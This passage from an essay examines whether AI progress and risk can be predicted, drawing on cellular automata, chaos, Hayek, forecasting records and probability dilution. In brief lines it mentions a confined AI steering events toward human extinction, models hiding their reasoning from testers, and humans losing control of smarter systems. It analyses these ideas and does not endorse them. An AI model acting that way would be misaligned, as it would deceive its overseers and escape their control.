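The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that for many systems, the only way to find out what the system will look like after a million steps is to work through all million steps or do an equally long calculation. He called this computational irreducibility, and Yampolskiy cites it to support his own view. If advanced AI systems are irreducible, nobody can work out in advance everything they will do.

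Wolfram studied computational irreducibility with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule sets the new colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some soon settle down, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram conjectured that most of the complicated ones are irreducible.

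The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether an observer could predict such a system by ignoring the details. Their method is called coarse-graining. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, gave each block a single new value that discarded some information, and looked for a rule that governed the blocks. They accepted a rule only if two procedures always gave the same answer. One runs the original system and then simplifies the result. The other simplifies the starting row and then runs the block rule. If A is one step of the original rule, B is one step of the block rule, C is the simplification and x is the starting row, the requirement is

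C(A^(N·t)(x)) = B^t(C(x))

for every starting row x and every number of steps t. The equation contains no margin of error, so a block rule that passes is exactly right about the features it keeps.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then followed rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from the edges. An observer who cares only about large black regions can therefore predict them, even though the individual cells look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not say whether they failed to find them for the other 16 because they lacked computing power or for a deeper reason.

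The result is weaker than the number makes it seem. Of the 256 rules, they knew of a proof of irreducibility only for rule 110, and the predictable behaviour they found there was trivial. One pattern of five cells can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, so an observer can predict that it will vanish. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a longer paper by the same physicists, gives a better example, an automaton with fourteen possible cell states that is also capable of any computation. Its coarse-grained version tracks three kinds of lasting structure. But the automaton's original design left some of its rules unspecified, and the physicists obtained this result by choosing to leave the cell unchanged in those cases.

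Physicists relied on coarse-grained prediction long before they studied cellular automata. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about 10^25 air molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Anyone can still predict that the air will not gather in one corner.

Some questions about an irreducible system may therefore still be answerable, but coarse-graining may not answer the question people care about most. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that each system allows only certain simplifications, and observers have to choose among those. The size of the black region in rule 146 can be predicted from a simplified description, but nobody has shown that this is possible for whether a superintelligent system will turn against its operators. Someone who claims to predict the general outcome of advanced AI has to show why that outcome does not depend on the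 details.

### Chaos on a pinball table

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change everything an observer wants to know. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that such differences are unavoidable because every instrument has limited precision and every calculation contains some error. More intelligence cannot remove all of this uncertainty.

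Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how quickly a small difference between two balls' paths grows. He imagined a ball bouncing between three disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

1. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The two directions differ by an angle of at least d/R.
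2. A bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L/R × d apart, which is 5d.

Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5^N × d. If the balls start one atom's width (10^-10 m) apart, after 12 bounces they are about 2.4 cm apart. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it.

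Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces. At the scale of atoms, quantum mechanics also limits prediction, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the path for more than 12 bounces.

A real pinball table slopes, so anyone can predict that the ball will end up at the bottom if the player stops hitting it, even though chaos makes its path there unpredictable.

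Heninger also argued that chaos limits skill, because a player who can't predict the ball can't plan to do consistently well. In a discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called this a non sequitur. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that brings it back, as Heninger himself had noted, so they don't need to know where it will be after 12 bounces. The commenter compared this with fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place by correcting small errors before they grow. Someone who can keep intervening needs to predict only as far ahead as the next correction.

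*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* rejects the argument that chaos would prevent a superintelligent system from outwitting humanity. The same reasoning would imply that people can't carry out plans, yet they do so in the same chaotic world. To show that machines could not do much better, defenders of the argument would have to show that humans have already found almost all the regularities that can be found.

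Chaos does count against some stories about AI. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which a confined system says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. It calls this plan ridiculous because the chain would depend at some point on something no intelligence can predict. The objection does not apply to simpler plans in which the system could watch events and adjust, because these would not depend on such a chain.

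AI Impacts also notes that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, as they do with the weather. This works when the averages are stable, but in some systems the averages may also change unpredictably. Meteorologists have records of many past summers, whereas forecasters of superintelligence have no earlier cases to average.

### Hayek's pattern predictions

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained why success in predicting how gases behave does not carry over to societies. A physicist can ignore individual molecules and use averages, but the outcome in a market depends on how particular people are connected and what each of them knows, and no observer can collect all of that information. Hayek thought the main obstacle was a lack of facts, since economists might have a good theory and still be unable to get the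 data it requires.

He thought economists could still make pattern predictions. His example in the lecture was a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the result, a spectator would need to know such things as each player's attention and the state of their muscles throughout the game. But a spectator who knew the rules of various games would soon recognize which one was being played and know what kinds of action to expect.

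Hayek had set out the idea in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), an essay for a volume in Popper's honour, using the theory of natural selection as an example. Biologists can't say which species will evolve next, but their theory rules out horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings.

Hayek insisted that pattern predictions must be falsifiable. In his Nobel lecture, he predicted that substantial unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating. In 1982, as inflation fell, American unemployment rose above 10%. This fits his prediction but does little to settle whether his theory was right, because rival theories also implied that reducing inflation would raise unemployment.

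Hayek also concluded that governments should cultivate society as a gardener tends plants, rather than try to shape it as a craftsman shapes an object. Opponents of pacing could appeal to this, but it does not follow from the limits of prediction alone. It also depends on his belief that markets use scattered knowledge better than any planner. Anyone who extends his view to AI has to argue that competition between developers deals equally well with the risk of a catastrophe.

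Both sides of the AI dispute have trouble meeting Hayek's requirement that a pattern prediction be open to refutation. Cowen's optimistic forecast has no date, so after any bad decade he could say that the benefits were still to come. Pessimists predict that humans would lose control of much smarter systems, but the decisive test would come too late to be of use. Both sides can do better by deriving claims that people can check sooner. Cowen's supporters could predict that AI will help those who defend computer networks more than those who attack them. Pessimists could predict that as models become more capable, they will more often hide their reasoning from the people who test them.

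## Testing the claim against the record of forecasts

The arguments of Popper, Yampolskiy and the rest don't rule out rough forecasts of AI, so "nobody can predict this" is mostly a claim about how well people forecast in practice. Readers can check it against what forecasters wrote before they knew the outcome.

A fair check counts every forecast that a person or group made, because anyone who guesses often enough will sometimes be right. It also accounts for how hard the questions were. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year and grades them a year later. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions looked when they were made. One way to allow for difficulty is to compare forecasters with a crude rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend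 will continue".

The check also has to treat different kinds of question separately. Someone who correctly predicts the speed of a trend may still get the date of an invention wrong, and someone who predicts both may still misjudge how society will use the invention.

### Trends in the cost of technology

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple forecasting rule on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened.

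Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Farmer and Lafond assumed that y changes each year by a steady amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its shocks accumulate. If a shortage raises a price by 20% this year, next year's change starts from the higher price and the old trend line no longer matters. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimated μ from the last m yearly changes and assumed that it would continue:

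forecast of y(t+τ) = y(t) + τ × (estimated μ)

Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks add up, and because any mistake about μ repeats itself every year. If the variance of the yearly shocks is the unit, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The shocks contribute τ and the mistake about μ contributes τ²/m. With m = 5, which Farmer and Lafond used for most of their tests, the formula gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead, 60 for ten years and 200 for twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of these values, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty.

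In 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, the errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the difference by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year. They chose the amount of carry-over to match the errors, so the match in overall size proves little. But a single value fitted all twenty horizons within the margin of error, which their choice could not guarantee. Forecasts up to eleven years ahead were not significantly biased in either direction. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

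Farmer and Lafond's forecasting rule used no knowledge of how the technologies worked, but it let them estimate, for example, that there was about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Anyone who claims that technological progress is unpredictable in general has to explain why such a crude rule did so well.

Farmer and Lafond's result is less reassuring for forecasters of AI. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They made that choice with the full record available, but a forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to exclude it. Experts underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, so a forecaster should expect large errors in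 a field that moves as quickly as AI. Cost forecasts are also of little help in predicting how people will use a technology. Someone in 1970 who correctly predicted the price of transistors could not have inferred from it that people would carry them in telephones.

### Trends in AI capabilities

The research group Epoch AI combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. This lets people compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best score rose steadily both before and after April 2024, but about 90% faster afterward, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted too little progress.

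*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also combines benchmarks and reports the same kind of error in a hindcast. Forecasts made with its method would have underestimated the most recent year of progress. Adding data from before 2023 made the error larger, whereas a longer record improved the forecasts for Farmer and Lafond's technologies. This difference suggests that AI's underlying rate of progress changed, in which case it could change again in either direction.

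AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

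Changes in the tests make all such comparisons harder. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale and that many of the observations came from a few sources.

### A worked example with METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, expresses an AI model's ability as a length of time. Its researchers measure or estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones. A model's horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself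 takes.

In the January 2026 table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. METR also gives three doubling times for the best models' horizons: about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If D is the doubling time and t is the number of days after the release of Opus 4.5, the projected horizon is

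320 minutes × 2^(t/D)

At the slowest rate, the horizon doubles 1.86 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 3.6 and gives 19 hours. The table shows the other results and the date on which each projection reaches 160 hours, or four working weeks.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | August 2027 |
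| 89 days | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours | February 2027 |

After one year the highest projection is nearly five times the lowest, and after two years about 23 times. All three rates come from the same table, and a forecaster could defend any of them. The long record is less sensitive to chance, but the short one is more relevant if progress did speed up in 2024.

Whether AI progress is unpredictable depends on the question. The three forecasts of how long a task AI will be able to handle in November 2027 range from less than two working weeks to most of a working year, but their dates for when AI will handle a month-long task are only seventeen months apart. A government deciding whether to prepare within five years could treat all three dates as equivalent.

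The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, a difference of roughly two doublings, or six to fourteen months of progress depending on the rate. Unlike an error in the rate, an error in the starting point does not grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

In March 2026, METR also corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would delay the dates in the table by only one or two months. The doubling times hardly changed. A chart that the writer Dror Poleg maintains, with data up to April 2026, gives 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

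Newer models should show which rate is right, but METR is running out of tasks hard enough for them to fail, which it needs to measure their limits. Lee (2026) describes the case of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model followed Opus 4.5 by about ten weeks, so the three rates predicted horizons of about 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours was above all three, but its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours included them. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The January set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

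Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd published this estimate about a year after Opus 4.5 came out, and the 131-day rate had predicted 37 hours. This is only a rough check, because Todd inferred the figure from other test scores and nobody measured it on tasks of that length.

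The psychologist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the measure sets a low bar, because a worker who fails half the time is not reliable. The objection matters a good deal for Opus 4.5, whose horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes when METR first tested it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

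### Particular abilities

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in the relevant fields. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

The participants underestimated AI progress. Three benchmarks tested mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The superforecasters had put the chances of the scores that models reached at 9%, 7% and 20%, and the specialists had put them at 21%, 25% and 44%. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and the specialists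 at 8.6%.

One surprise of this size proves little, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Four in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although the questions are related, so a single misjudgement about language models could explain them all.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

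The error continued in later surveys. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so reaching the 2030 forecast five years early depended on only a few problems.

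In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

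*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes from earlier cases that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best score jumped from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release. But "consistently" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in careers connected with AI, forecast benchmark results a year ahead:

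| Benchmark | Score at end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too low |

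A forecast of no change would have been less accurate on all five. These respondents followed AI closely, and most expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2040, which may be why they did better than the tournament's participants. They also forecast only one year ahead, and Farmer and Lafond's formula predicts smaller errors over shorter periods.

### Dates

People who expected fast progress have made the opposite mistake. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then develop into superintelligence during 2027. Early in 2026 the group compared the pace of actual progress in 2025 with the scenario's for each quantity it had predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

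At 65% of the predicted pace, the twenty-one months from publication to the beginning of 2027 become about thirty-two, so the final phase starts in late 2027 and ends in the middle of 2029 instead of December 2027. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its adjusted dates are later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The 65% figure also depends on how the group averages. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power.

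The average includes errors in both directions. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted, while its annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. During 2025, members of the group pushed back their own expected dates for advanced AI.

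One of these errors may have changed direction by November 2026. The group's grading had said that AI was speeding up AI research by less than the scenario required, a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. After METR's report on Anthropic, the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged reality to be several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. The comparison is loose because METR measured the pace of all progress at one company, which is not quite the quantity in the scenario. Still, within about a year, the forecast dates moved later and then some people moved them earlier again.

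Forecasts of the largest milestones have no record to check yet. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier and the same chance of 2065 or later. Irving expects superintelligence within two or three years, and Vinge's deadline of 2030 has not yet passed. Forecasters can make many predictions about next year's benchmarks and learn from their errors, but they cannot do this for the first arrival of superintelligence because it is a single event.

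### Social effects

The respondents who forecast benchmark results well for 2025 were less accurate about AI revenue and public concern. They underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized $16 billion when the total was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on these matters than on benchmarks.

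A similar warning comes from the 2022 tournament, where participants were too optimistic about green technology, which depends on factories, subsidies and buyers as well as invention. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the specialists predicted 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

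Naam argues that forecasts of AI's usefulness at work have been much too high. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' use of AI. On his reading, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark are more than thirty times longer, and those in the original *AI 2027* are more than a hundred times longer.

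Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may need as little as a tenth of that. Naam allows for this, but a tenfold difference does not fully explain a thirtyfold gap. He also finds that the OpenAI figure, which he adjusted upward for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, someone could forecast next year's benchmark scores accurately and still be badly wrong about how much work AI will do.

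### Whether skill carries over to forecasting harm

Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, uses the record of forecasts against Cowen's claim that nobody can predict the danger. Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, recalls that Cowen had said much the same about AI progress a year earlier. When another writer argued that very capable AI could come soon, Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. Rapid progress followed. Aschenbrenner says that the people who saw it coming were building the systems, and that the same people now worry about controlling them. He names Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, as well as Dario Amodei and others who helped build GPT-3 and then left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. In full, his argument runs:

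1. These people correctly predicted rapid progress in AI.
2. They say that nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems reliably.
3. (Unstated) People who are good at predicting AI progress are also good at judging this danger.
4. Therefore others should take the danger seriously.

The first premise weakens the claim that AI is beyond all prediction, although Cowen can reply that he always made an exception for the short term. But Aschenbrenner chose his examples after the outcomes were known. A proper test would start with everyone who made forecasts in, say, 2018, and would include any successful forecasters who were not worried. The builders also helped their own predictions come true. A company that expects larger models to work better, and spends heavily on building them, is partly forecasting its own behaviour, which gives it no special insight into whether the models will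 do harm.

Aschenbrenner's unstated premise is the one that most needs evidence, and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for some. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risks, including human extinction, and found correlations close to zero. This is a weak test of the premise because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so it could have missed a link between skill at forecasting AI in particular and good judgement about its dangers.

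The specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on the AI questions, which seems to favour Aschenbrenner, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters on both sets of questions, so they could have done better on AI because they tend to expect rapid progress and AI happened to advance quickly.

Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey offers a more direct comparison, because the same people forecast both capabilities and risks. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Yet they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during the year, which it did. If anything, this forecast suggests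 that people who feared AI were not worried enough, although the rating reflects OpenAI's judgement of what its models could help someone do rather than any actual harm.

Some individual forecasters have more impressive records. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. Aschenbrenner published his forecasts in a series of essays in 2024, in which he expected human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of them as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The clearly wrong forecast, that freely available models would fall behind, concerned competition between developers,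 so it was closer to a social forecast than a technical one.

Even if skill did carry over, the worried forecasters disagree about how serious the danger is. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years, a tenth of Irving's figure for AI killing everyone. He thought a six-month pause would achieve little at the time, and he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China while spending far more on safety research. Listening to the people who were right therefore supports slowing down only if one chooses which of them to follow.

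His argument is stronger if the second premise describes the present. People who build AI systems are well placed to know whether they have a reliable way of controlling them, just as a structural engineer can say that nobody has tested a design for a bridge. That takes expertise but not a good record of prediction. To say how likely a disaster is, the same people have to make a forecast, and nobody has a record yet on forecasts of that kind. The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, and the institute then plans to check whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views on the long-term risks.

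## Judging what ignorance implies about probability

Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so anyone estimating the chance of one starts close to ignorance. Many people conclude that the danger must be small. Scott Alexander called this mistake the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen's essay. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. Alexander rejects this inference but leaves open whether AI will turn out fine. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he too expected people to survive, and he wrote that the argument would still be bad if AI never did any harm.

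Hardly anyone would defend the fallacy in that form, so Alexander looked for a stronger argument that Cowen might have meant and considered three: that the base rate for human extinction is very low, that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, and that a danger counts as having zero probability until somebody proves it.

### Low base rates

The base rate, meaning the frequency of an event in past cases, might justify a very low estimate of the risk of human extinction. Nothing has killed all humans so far, and radical uncertainty means there is no strong evidence to change the estimate. Alexander responds with an example in which astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Most people would still worry, even though no starship has ever killed anyone.

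The difficulty is choosing the reference class. Alexander says an optimist could point to a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, none of which wiped out humanity. A pessimist could answer with the dozen or so times a more intelligent species replaced the human ancestors it came from. LessWrong users call this exchange "reference class tennis".

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a chance from a short record, can be applied to both records. If an event happened s times in n cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). No extinctions in 100 inventions gives 1/102, or about 1%, and twelve in twelve for the species gives 13/14, or about 93%. A person who is unsure which comparison is right can take a weighted average. Giving the species only 5% of the weight gives an estimate of 5.6%. To keep the estimate below 2%, someone who says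 that nobody knows must still be about 99% sure that inventions are the right comparison.

A frightening comparison doesn't automatically deserve 5% of the weight. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same part of East Africa for nearly half a million years, so it is doubtful that one simply wiped out the other, and no early species designed its successor. The record of inventions has a different flaw. People looking back will always find that no invention has killed everybody, because if one had, nobody would be left to look.

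One way to choose between reference classes is to ask what produced the outcomes in each. A printing press has no plans of its own, so how far past inventions are a guide to superintelligence depends on whether a superintelligent system would have plans, which is a question about how AI works. Alexander doesn't claim to have settled that question, but he objects that Cowen gives no argument for one class over another.

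A reader commenting on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, suggests a reading of Cowen that Alexander leaves out. Cowen may have meant that modern civilization depends on optimism about the unknown and on letting people act on their own judgement, and that it should keep doing what has worked. The argument would then rest on the record of this approach rather than the record of past inventions. The approach has a good record, but that record also contains only mistakes that people survived.

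### Counting outcomes

Cowen wrote that extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". Alexander takes this to mean that if extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, its chance is 1%.

If we treat every outcome on a list as equally likely, the probability we get for each depends on how we divide up the outcomes, even if we learn nothing new about AI. Suppose someone lists eight ways advanced AI could turn out, seven good and one extinction. Extinction then has a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. If a second person splits the seven good outcomes into 99, perhaps by distinguishing a world in which AI cures cancer first from one in which it cures malaria first, the probability of extinction falls to 1%. If a third person keeps the seven good outcomes but splits extinction into 93 kinds, according to the weapon used, the probability rises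 to 93%.

The mistake is to assign equal probabilities again after splitting the good outcomes. If the seven good outcomes together had a probability of 87.5%, dividing them into 99 leaves an average of about 0.9% for each, and extinction stays at 12.5%. Equal probabilities are reasonable for a die because its faces were made alike, but nobody has a similar reason to think that the futures on a list are equally likely. Cowen is right that any one detailed story about AI is improbable, but "extinction" covers every story that ends with no people, and many improbable stories can add up to a substantial probability.

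Pessimists sometimes argue that a superintelligent system would probably get rid of humans because most of the goals it could have would leave no room for them. This treats all possible goals as equally likely, although developers do not choose a system's goals at random. The number of bad goals matters only if there is some reason to think that the goals produced by training are more or less random.

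### Absence of proof and even odds

People often treat a danger's probability as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. This doesn't describe Cowen well, since he grants that extinction is possible. But Alexander recalls an example from early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people worried that the virus could spread between humans and doctors replied that there was no evidence of it. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence against it either.

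How much a lack of evidence should reassure people depends on how hard anyone has looked. Suppose experts put the chance of some danger at 20%, and a test would detect the danger four times out of five if it existed and would never give a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%

If nobody runs the test, the chance stays at 20%. Developers have tested existing models in many ways, but they have no superintelligent system to test.

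Alexander also says that a person who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50% probability, as when asked whether bloxors are greeblic (he made up both words). This rule is the counting argument with only two outcomes, and it fails the same test. For example, AI can cause human extinction in at most one of the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s, but the rule gives each decade a 50% probability, for a total of 150%.

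Alexander could correctly reply that anyone who sees that the three claims exclude each other is not totally uncertain about them. But nobody who argues about AI is totally uncertain about it either, so none of them can use the rule. His own 33% does not come from the rule, and he says that he thought about the question a lot. He uses the rule mainly to challenge people who give a figure other than 50% to offer reasons, because their uncertainty did not produce that figure, but people who give 50% have to offer reasons too.

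### Worse data and a lower risk

Engineers who protect satellites face a version of this problem that they can quantify. When a satellite and a piece of debris are about to pass close together, tracking data give an estimate, with some error, of how far apart they will be. Hejduk and Snow, in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, describe the usual practice at NASA and other major centres. Analysts calculate a probability of collision, and if it is above a threshold, the operator should act, usually by moving the satellite.

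Suppose the two objects collide if their centres pass within R = 10 metres of each other, which is their combined radius. The best estimate of the miss distance is zero, a direct hit. The error follows a normal distribution of the same width σ in every direction across the path. The probability that the true distance lies between r and r + dr is then (r/σ²) × exp(−r²/2σ²) dr, and adding this up from 0 to R gives

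P = 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²)

| Error σ | Calculated probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 86% |
| 10 m | 39% |
| 20 m | 12% |
| 50 m | 2% |
| 100 m | 0.5% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% |

The best estimate in every row is a direct hit. The rows differ only in the quality of the data, and the satellite appears safer as the data get worse. At σ = 1,000 m, the calculated probability of a collision is below one in 10,000, a common threshold for action, so an operator who relied on that number alone would do nothing.

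Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, trace this effect, known as probability dilution, to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. If a faulty thruster pushed one object hard in a random direction, a miss really would become more likely. Replacing a good radar with a bad one spreads out the estimates but doesn't change the objects' paths. At σ = 100 m, the operator will calculate at least a 99.5% chance of safety, whatever the radar shows and wherever the objects are. With a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA analysts used for high-risk events, no reading could raise the alarm once σ exceeds about 340 m.

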